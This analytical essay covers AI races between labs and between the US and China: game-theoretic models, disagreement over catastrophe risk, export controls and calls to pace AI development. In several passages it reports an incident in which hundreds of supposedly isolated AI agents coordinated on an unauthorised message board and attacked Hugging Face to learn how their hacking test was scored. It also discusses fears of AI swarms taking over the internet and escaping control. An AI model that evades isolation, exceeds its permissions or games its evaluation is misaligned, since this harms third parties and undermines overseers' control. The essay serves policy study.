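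Another difficulty is that Fudenberg and Koh assume safety improves at a steady rate without any effort from companies, when in fact companies choose how much to put into it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a single lab under a regulator can move computing power from customers to safety research early on. This cuts the risk from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying new capabilities, or from 25 to 14 per cent in a less dangerous case. Competing labs would probably waste part of such a gain. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every racing lab puts into safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs respond by putting 75 per cent into capability research instead of 50, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. With the same share for safety and a shared speed limit, the risk would be 4 per cent.

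The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know exactly where the safety line is and how dangerous it is to cross. No AI company knows either of these things, and the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments mostly failed to cooperate when they were unsure where a threshold was.

Finally, these firms care only about profit, so they would count a disaster that killed everyone as no worse than bankruptcy. Suppose ten years of racing carried a 5 per cent chance of extinction, or about half a per cent a year. In the running example that is far below the lower cutoff, and both firms would race. Pacing would break even only if each firm counted extinction as a loss of about 71 years of profit, or five times what the company is worth when it paces, on top of its own ruin. An investor might never count such a loss, but a government responsible for millions of lives should easily be able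 to justify doing so.

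## What if rivals disagree about the risk or cannot see it?

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know where the danger begins and agree on how large it is. Nuclear rivals knew this less exactly, but both sides thought nuclear war would be a disaster, and each could watch the other's forces go on alert. AI rivals may not agree that they face much shared danger.

### The doubter's advantage

Suppose country A will tolerate a risk of up to 8 per cent and country B up to 5 per cent. If they estimate risk identically, B reaches its limit first. Now suppose B's estimate of every risk is a tenth of A's. When A estimates the risk at 8 per cent, B estimates it at 0.8 per cent and carries on. B would not yield until A's estimate reached 50 per cent, so A yields first. If both countries know all this, A yields at once.

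B has won because it sees less danger, even though it would give up sooner than A if both saw the same danger. If B's estimate is k times A's, B reaches its 5 per cent limit when A's estimate is 5%/k. That is above A's limit of 8 per cent whenever k is below 0.625, so B would still win if it put the danger at 60 per cent of A's figure.

A also finds B hard to coerce. In Schelling's small game, if the disaster is ninety-nine times as bad as the prize is good, and a fifth of the danger remains after the opponent complies, a threat is worth making when both sides put its risk between about 1.2 and 5 per cent. But A rates the danger higher than B does. To make B see the more than 1.2 per cent risk needed for it to comply, A must create a risk that A itself puts at 12.5 per cent, which is so far above the 5 per cent limit that A would lose by making the threat. B can make A comply with a risk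 that B puts at little more than 0.1 per cent. B may do this without intending a threat, simply by carrying on with work it considers safe.

In a nuclear crisis, A's fear would at least limit the risk by leading A to concede. If A is right about the danger, two countries that shared B's doubts could let the true risk climb to 50 per cent before the less resolute one conceded. In an AI race, A's concession leaves the technology with the country that worries less about it, which may be reason enough for A not to concede.

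Rivals can also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* leaves such differences to future work, but its formulas suggest that a less worried country can pull a moderately worried rival into a race, though not a very worried one. In the paper's winner-takes-all race between equals, a country always races if it thinks the gap between defeat and catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat, and always pauses if it thinks the ratio is above 8.9. If A puts the ratio at 5 and B puts it at 1, B races whatever A does. A then races too, although it would have paused if B had agreed with it.

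### Reasons to feign doubt

If doubting the danger helps a side win disputes, both sides have a reason to look doubtful. Either side can say that the danger is exaggerated without sacrificing anything, so a rival should give such statements little weight. Actions are more convincing. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under control, after its two leaders resigned. A rival could take a step like that as a sign that the company saw little danger, whatever the real reason.

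Real ignorance of the danger would work better than pretending not to see it. A government can win if its rivals know it can't see the danger, just as a driver in Chicken can win if the other driver knows he can't swerve. The government might decline to fund research into loss of control, or appoint advisers known to dismiss that risk. Its advantage lasts only as long as it acts on its false belief, and acting on that belief is dangerous.

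A side that wants its rival to stop has an incentive to exaggerate the risk, which makes even honest warnings suspect. Fudenberg and Koh note that when the heads of American AI companies called for pacing in 2026, some critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. A Chinese official could just as easily be suspicious of an American proposal to halt while America is ahead.

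A variant of the deposit that Tan proposes could help to show whether a developer really doubts the risk or is only pretending to. In his scheme, a developer that deploys without a safety certificate loses the deposit whether or not its system fails. In the variant, it would lose the deposit only if the system failed. With a deposit of 100, a developer that really believed the chance of failure was 2 per cent would expect to lose 2, while one that privately believed it was 20 per cent would expect to lose 20. If a developer claimed to doubt the risk but refused to put up the money, its rival would have some reason to suspect the claim. The variant would work only for accidents that left somebody able to keep the deposit.

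### The saviour premium

A developer can also believe that AI is very dangerous, but less so in its own hands. Tan calls the extra reason this gives it to deploy first the "saviour premium". Let π_self be the chance that the developer's own system is safe, in its own opinion, and π_rival the chance that its rival's is. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the developer prefers leading to following once the technology's value passes

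[I − D(π_self − π_rival)]/π_self,

where I is again the cost of deployment and D the loss from a catastrophe. When the two chances are equal, D drops out, as in Tan's main result. Otherwise it matters a great deal. The table assumes that deployment costs 10 and that the developer gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe.

| Chance it gives the rival's system of being safe | Value above which it would rather lead, if D is 100 | The same, if D is 1,000 |
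|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 79% | 11.3 | 0 |
| 75% | 6.3 | Below 0 |

With the larger catastrophe, a developer that believes its system is just one percentage point less likely to cause it than its rival's would rather deploy a worthless system than let the rival go first. In this case, a worse catastrophe speeds up deployment. If each developer believes it is the safer one, both will hurry, even though they can't both be right.

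Tan finds this reasoning in the statements of company leaders. Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to the AI that OpenAI and Google were building. Tan also cites OpenAI's Sam Altman as arguing that American-led AGI is a hedge against authoritarian alternatives, but that argument is more about who controls AI than whether anyone can control it. The statements show that the belief is common, but they are poor evidence of how much it speeds up any of the companies, since all three also hope to make money.

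As before, both developers might also be able to wait. Suppose the technology is worth 20, D is 1,000 and the developer gives its rival's system a 75 per cent chance of being safe. Leading is worth −194, following −250 and waiting together 0. The developer should wait if it thinks its rival is less than about 78 per cent likely to deploy. If it thought both systems equally safe, the threshold would be 97 per cent. The saviour premium means a developer must trust its rival more before it will wait, though it doesn't make a race inevitable.

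### The unilateralist's curse

In 2016 Nick Bostrom and two co-authors coined the term "unilateralist's curse" for a problem that arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects them all. If each relies on his own judgement, the step happens as soon as the most optimistic of them approves. Suppose five developers assess a system that is too dangerous to deploy, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one deploys it is 41 per cent. With ten developers, the chance is 65 per cent.

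This can happen even if none of the developers is greedy or hostile. Real developers read the same research and use similar tests, so their mistakes would overlap. Compared with independent mistakes, that would make it less likely that at least one developer errs, but more likely that they all err together.

Tan's formula works in nearly the opposite way to the curse, though he presents it as a formal version of it. Under the curse, the developer that worries least moves first, whereas in Tan's formula the developer that worries most about catastrophe and trusts its rival least has the strongest reason to move first. Both can happen in the same race, with an optimist moving first and a pessimist trying to finish before the optimist does.

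### How far apart are the estimates?

A tenfold disagreement is plausible. Gan tries both 75 and 25 per cent as the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race. In 2023 a survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked 1,321 of them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people attending a talk at Harvard. Their mean answer before the talk was 50.5 per cent. People who go to a talk on existential risk are not typical, but their answers show how much estimates vary between groups.

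The wording of survey questions also matters. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the 2023 survey. He declined because he thought many of the questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

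Open questions produce different answers. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most. Only 3 per cent gave priority to existential risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 international experts which three of 24 kinds of harm concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with just 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent.

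These results don't contradict the 2023 survey. A researcher can think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still worry more about harms that seem more likely or more immediate. But a government whose advisers think this way may not treat the risk of extinction as a reason to concede anything.

Part of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If learning about the subject makes people worry, information could bring rivals closer to agreement. But it is just as possible that people read about it because they already worry.

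There is less evidence about officials. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) introduces a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American research organisation. *AI and the Future of National Security*, IST's report of the results, shows that 54 per cent of respondents expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. An official can fear such a war without expecting anyone to lose control of AI.

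Many ordinary Americans are worried about AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. It also cites 2025 polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64 per cent wanted superintelligence to wait until developers could show that it was safe and controllable, a policy the institute campaigns for. The few surveys of Chinese respondents have generally found less concern than Western ones, but also strong support for regulation.

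Some Chinese experts take the danger seriously. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the country's new AI safety body raises the standing of experts who appear genuinely worried about catastrophe, although safety remains a lower policy priority than economic growth. Chinese and American computer scientists have appeared together to warn about AI, and *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) proposes joint risk assessments. But nobody seems to have asked comparable groups of American and Chinese officials to estimate the probability of loss of control, so it is unknown how much the two governments disagree about the risk.

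Rivals who disagree about the danger may also disagree about how to reduce it. Gan also asks why racing labs run more risk than labs under a common speed limit. If catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent likely, competition for the commercial prize explains about 65 per cent of the difference. If it is 25 per cent likely, competition explains 44 per cent, and most of the difference arises because each lab bears only part of the danger it creates. A government that accepted the 75 per cent estimate would have more reason to make the prize less decisive, while one that accepted the 25 per cent estimate might focus more on making labs pay for the harm they risk.

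### Seeing how close a rival is

Even rivals that agree about the danger may not know how far ahead the other is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the team with the highest score for skill minus safety always wins. Here a state whose score is higher by k wins with probability

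1/(1 + e^(−mk)),

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 2 and an 88 per cent chance when m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety buys a larger advantage.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's, states that know only their own, and states that know both. States that know neither take the least risk, since they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Learning the rival's capability makes states compete less if the gap is wide, but sacrifice safety to get ahead if they are nearly level. In the most decisive race, with an enmity of 0.9, the leader chooses 50 per cent safety when the gap in capability is 0.45 but only 10 per cent when it is 0.09. As a result, openness lowers the overall risk when luck plays a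 large part and raises it when small leads decide the race. In their main illustration, the effect reverses when m is about 6.

The model also covers races in which the eventual loser runs dangerous tests. Each state can then remove only part of the danger by being careful, so it takes less care. When both states contribute equally to the danger, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, safety falls to 55 per cent of its earlier level. This kind of race seems closer to AI development than one in which only the winner can cause an accident.

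Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with an example from the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. In their account, a state that wrongly believed it was behind took risks that better information might have prevented. But after learning the truth, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so bad intelligence can't explain most of the build-up.

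Two other cases fit the model better. The public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it had a close rival, and it launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race. These cases are a weak test of the model, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it.

### Is ambiguity worse than speed?

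In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree about whether uncertainty or haste is the greater danger. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks uncertainty is more dangerous because states that can't tell what a rival's AI is for will assume the worst, arm themselves and perhaps strike early. She compares the years before AGI with the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer the uncertain period lasts, the more chances there are for a mistake, so she prefers fast development that rivals can follow through published test results and computing use. Once AGI exists, she expects it to help leaders foresee how an adversary would react.

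Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the problem. Companies that once held back new models for many months now often give outside testers a few days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do.

Kreps's argument supports openness better than it supports speed. Suppose the murky period would last twenty years, with a 2 per cent chance each year of a disastrous misreading. The total risk is 33 per cent, and halving the period cuts it to 18 per cent. But if moving twice as fast also doubles the yearly chance, because leaders have less time to understand each new development, the total stays at about 33 per cent. Kreps is mainly concerned with war between states, but a faster race could make war less likely while making accidents more likely. Openness could do the same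 if closely matched developers responded by cutting corners.

Openness may also be hard to achieve. According to AI Frontiers, governments can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model built cheaply, and senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Progress may come in sudden bursts and at many separate laboratories. Spying on a rival to monitor its progress can look like stealing its technology.

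A government with poor information can miss a real breakthrough or see one that isn't there. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud-computing service, and the United States might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is close to a breakthrough, and that warning signs appear 90 per cent of the time when it is close and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. If the signs appear, the chance that the rival is close is only 32 per cent. DeepSeek's success shows that a cheap model can surprise a government, though a project using a large share of a country's chips and electricity would be harder to hide.

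Hidden progress also makes pacing harder to sustain, as Fudenberg and Koh found. Pacing is harder still in a contest in risk, because a developer's safety work is even less visible than its capability.

### What a public accident can teach

A public accident gives everyone the same evidence. The evaluator METR investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how OpenAI would score their hacking test. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

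Shared evidence can narrow a disagreement without ending it. Suppose A is 80 per cent confident that current methods can't keep advanced AI under control, and B is 8 per cent confident. An incident then occurs that both consider three times as likely if current methods are inadequate. A should now be 92 per cent confident and B 21 per cent. The gap in percentage points has hardly changed, but B's figure has risen from a tenth of A's to more than a fifth. If their estimates of the risk of catastrophe rise in proportion, B would reach its tolerable risk of 5 per cent when A saw a risk of about 22 per cent, down from 50. A would still yield first. After three such incidents, all independent, B's confidence would be about 70 per cent of A's, and B would yield first.

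This assumes that both rivals draw the same lesson from the incident. Someone who already worries about AI can point out that hundreds of agents attacked a real company to do well in a test. A doubter can answer that the agents were trying to score well, not gain power, and that engineers can fix a badly isolated test. If the doubter thinks the incident was just as likely whether or not the worry is justified, it should not change his mind.

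An incident can also change what rivals think of each other. A Chinese developer might conclude from the break-in that American companies are careless, without becoming more worried about its own systems. In the earlier table, lowering the rival's chance of being safe from 80 to 75 per cent halves the value at which a developer would rather lead, even with the smaller catastrophe. Tan gives a different reason why a warning shot could speed up a race between developers who each think they are safer. They may conclude from it that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, which increases the saviour premium.

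Public concern grew in the months after the break-in, but how much the incident contributed is unclear. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) traces an online panic in September to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, after which millions of people learned that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, or higher. The surveys of researchers came before the break-in, and IST's survey of officials came afterwards but had no earlier round for comparison, so none of these surveys can show whether the incident reduced disagreement between doubters and believers.

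## Are governments and AI companies bargaining with risk today?

A government that used the danger from AI to bargain would tell its rival what it wanted and offer to slow down in return. It might also take visible risks that brought it nothing but bargaining power. A government that only wanted to win would work fast, guard its secrets and play down the danger. These signs overlap, because a government that is bargaining may also pretend to doubt the danger, and countries bargain over AI in ways that have nothing to do with catastrophe. During 2025 and 2026 the United States and China bargained over chips, minerals and tariffs, and the heads of several American companies said they wanted the whole industry to slow down. Examples of anyone using the danger itself as a threat are much harder to find.

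### What the two governments say they want

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which describes AI as a race for global dominance that the United States and its allies must win. The plan supports research on understanding and controlling AI systems, but it includes no offer to slow down if China does. Three days later China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for international cooperation on safety, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI with headquarters in Shanghai.

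The American document is a plan for ordinary competition, while the Chinese one is an offer to cooperate. The offer required little of China, which did not promise to hold back its own developers and, as the country that is behind, has an interest in rules that bind the leader.

Washington has since shown that it can stop American companies. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the government took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that they were Anthropic's best models and that the government later restricted access to OpenAI's as well.

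A president who wanted to use the companies' haste as a threat would need this power, since China would concede only if he could make them slow down afterwards. But withdrawing a product doesn't stop a company from developing its successor. The shutdown was also a domestic measure, and Washington did not present it to Beijing as a concession.

### Chips for magnets and money

Export controls on advanced chips are the strongest leverage the United States has over Chinese AI. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed course in July. China had meanwhile restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the chip sales were part of the deal over magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per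 cent of its revenue from the sales. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent.

Both countries used coercion here, and it worked to some extent. Each withheld something the other needed and released it in exchange for something it wanted. Washington got magnets and money for its chips, but no limits on Chinese AI. Neither side relied on the risk of catastrophe to put pressure on the other.

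These deals may also have made the controls less useful for winning restraint later. If Chinese officials think Washington will trade the controls away, they can wait for better terms. If they think the controls are meant to keep China behind permanently, they have no reason to make concessions, because the pressure would continue anyway. After Washington allowed exports of the H20, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it, which reduced its value as a bargaining tool.

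### Safety policies with an escape clause

Leading AI companies publish policies that set out which safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. As Kreps and colleagues noted, the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all leave room to relax those safeguards if competitors do less.

Under its April 2025 policy, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risk has changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy that year had a similar clause, but Anthropic also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind said only that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted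 similar ones.

As written, such clauses resemble the rule in Fudenberg and Koh's model that each firm holds back only as long as the other does. A company thinking of dropping its safeguards would know that others might follow. But a threat of shared danger works only if the response makes the world more dangerous, and OpenAI has promised that its response won't. All three companies also say only what they may do, without committing to it. The clauses look more like protection against losing customers to a careless competitor, an ordinary competitive concern. The text doesn't show whether anyone at these companies also hoped to deter competitors.

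The usual justification is that a company adds little danger by dropping a safeguard that a rival has already dropped. This is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one model, a second model that offers the same help adds less danger.

This argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each company's system could escape separately. Suppose a rival's system carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a company would raise its own system's risk from 1 to 3 per cent by dropping safeguards. The combined risk would rise from 5.95 to 7.85 per cent. This is an increase of 1.9 percentage points, nearly the same as the 2 points the company would add if the rival didn't exist.

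### The call to pace the frontier

In September 2026 several company heads asked for a slowdown. The break-in at Hugging Face had already alarmed people in the industry when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his announcement, which had 172 million views on X.

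Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in the Hugging Face break-in, hundreds of agents had attacked targets nobody told them to attack. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely.

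He had thought a pause made little sense when campaigners first proposed one in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act effectively in the world. Studying their faults would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He argued that current models offer plenty to study, and that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps:

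- Each leading company would give independent evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. They would check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law might otherwise prevent it.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

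Anthropic committed to the first step, letting outsiders watch its work, whatever others did. It did not yet promise to slow down. The commitment is still a real offer to cooperate, because companies have trouble trusting any agreed pace when they cannot see each other's internal progress. A company using danger as a threat would instead have shown its rivals how much risk it was prepared to take.

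According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed by that night, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was also in favour. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days before the essay appeared. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman described AI development as "walking a narrow middle path".

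These companies gave up little by agreeing in principle. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, describes what was missing. Leicht said that the industry had to decide what companies would limit, such as their models' abilities, their use of computing power or the share of resources they put into new systems. It then needed a way to check compliance and a government willing to enforce the agreement on companies that refused. He warned that if even one major developer stayed outside, the world would face almost as much risk. Some people also argued that the president could use competition law to stop the companies from coordinating.

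### The employees' letter

Employees of the leading AI companies made a more modest request in an open letter, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. The world lacked these tools, they wrote, and every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures, and Leicht and Singer put the number at nearly 1,400 by mid-September.

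Mowshowitz points out that the signatories were asking for preparations, not an immediate change of speed. This fits a trust dilemma. A government could later use the tools they asked for in a bargain, but the signatories were not demanding concessions from anyone. Singer cautions that the science of verification is young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

### Safety or self-interest?

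Critics suspected that the companies wanted to protect their own position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He wrote that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, while telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, called pacing a "moat" against competitors and said that existential risk had come to serve as marketing for Anthropic.

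A common speed limit could benefit the leader by making overtaking harder. It might also keep out new companies that couldn't afford the required evaluations. But Altman and Musk supported the idea even though Karpf thought Anthropic was beating OpenAI. A limit that only froze the ranking would have served them poorly, though they might still have gained by spending less on the race or by keeping newcomers out.

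Huang's opposition proves no more about motives than Amodei's support does, because Nvidia earns more when companies buy more chips. A proposal can be both sincere and profitable, and the public record isn't enough to tell which motive is behind it. Inspections are better evidence of motives than essays, because a company seeking only protection would want rules that burdened newcomers more than itself, while outside evaluators with access to Anthropic's internal work could embarrass Anthropic first.

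### Both governments refuse

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He also said that the United States was ahead of China and repeated his slogan about winning AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). He then told reporters that he was not playing down the risk.

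In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) argues that Trump refuses to slow AI down because he sees it as a central contest with China and thinks the United States will win by regulating as little as possible. Congress was divided, and Garekar thought major safety laws were unlikely before a serious incident.

Within days, Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helped China, and Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) also reports that European governments said halting AI was not an option. The American and Chinese reactions show how hard it is to warn a rival about a shared danger, since each side assumed the warning served the other.

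Trump's words fit a plain race, in which leaders move fast and deny the danger. They might also fit a bargaining strategy in which a leader pretends to doubt the danger so that his rival gives way first. But he was answering American executives who wanted limits, and a leader bluffing China would have had to tell China what he wanted. His private estimate of the risk is unknown.

### Asking China to slow down and stay behind

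Amodei treated China as both a partner in the slowdown and a rival that the slowdown must not help. Castillo and Chan report that he warned everyone, not just Americans, would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead, but also thought global pacing would need China's cooperation. He asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the angry response from China, whose foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance.

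Despite its reply, China had shown concern about the dangers of AI. The head of its Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. Singer thinks China's reaction reflected the state of its relations with the United States, and could change if Chinese companies found evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Some American writers were also unconvinced. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for a new Cold War. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asked how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.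 He also asked how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage, and why anyone should assume it would still control an AI powerful enough to provide that advantage.

Amodei's plan lacked something essential to coercion, a way for China to end the pressure by agreeing, because he wanted the chip controls to stay even if China cooperated. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues instead that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to win a deal that binds both countries.

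The made-up values below show why it matters whether the throttling is conditional. Each number is what an outcome would be worth to China.

| | The United States throttles China | The United States does not throttle China |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 20 | 50 |
| Both countries pace | 15 | 40 |

If the United States never throttles China, China prefers racing (worth 50) to pacing (worth 40). If the United States throttles China whatever it does, China still prefers racing, by 20 to 15. China accepts a pacing deal only if the throttling will stop when it agrees and continue if it refuses, because pacing is then worth 40 and racing 20.

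This would be coercion, and it would come closer to meeting Schelling's conditions than anything either government has tried. But the pressure on China would come from the certain harm of falling behind, not from a risk of catastrophe. The shared danger would instead give both countries a reason to want a mutual slowdown.

Supporters of export controls often similarly argue that a country should not give up its advantage before it has a treaty. But if throttling works well, the United States may feel so far ahead that it no longer wants to slow down, as leaders with distant rivals sometimes do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. China would have reason to fear this and would want chip deliveries to start early in any deal.

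### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. Before the visit, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that there was an opening to cooperate on the most dangerous risks, and this proved roughly right.

Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted new limits (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and described the Department of Justice as the main safeguard (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). The two sides agreed to keep talking about AI and to discuss a way of notifying each other about incidents.

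Accounts differ on what the meeting produced. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said it had led to no specific new developments on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* presents the channel as a firm agreement and reports that the two leaders also decided to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In a later essay, Amodei praised the White House for taking steps to establish an incident hotline.

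The firmer commitments were about trade. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) lists an extended truce over tariffs, a Chinese promise to buy American coal, and plans to recommend better tariffs on up to $30 billion of goods in each direction. So the two governments could exchange concessions, but they did not exchange any for restraint in AI.

An incident channel could still be useful. If AI agents from an American laboratory attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Beijing might think that the US government had ordered the attack. A quick and believable explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation. But the channel would not stop agents from escaping or slow the development of more capable ones.

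The channel counts as cooperation, but it doesn't rule out brinkmanship. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and went on threatening each other for decades. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts say the United States and China share the risk but are still competing.

Xi's call for human control is difficult to interpret because any of three motives would lead him to make it. He may fear losing control of AI, want to appear more responsible than Trump, or hope to slow the country that is ahead. A Chinese offer to open its own laboratories to inspection would be more informative, because China would lose something by making it if the fear was insincere.

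### From the White House accord to December

On 29 September, a few days after Xi left, Trump gathered the heads of leading technology companies at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

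The accord shows that the administration did not think every safety measure would help China. But the accord did not limit the speed of AI development, and a rival government cannot rely on a voluntary promise. To trade American restraint for Chinese restraint, Washington would have needed a limit that it could both enforce and lift.

In November, Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that developers and governments can change the odds of disaster through their choices, so building AI is not like rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. He still considered a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself without human involvement, and pacing of the frontier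 as a whole. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken other voluntary steps in the same direction.

He also described how he hoped Anthropic would influence its competitors. When candidates choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It is an attempt to change competitors' behaviour without threats, by making caution an advantage in hiring and sales. He admitted that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

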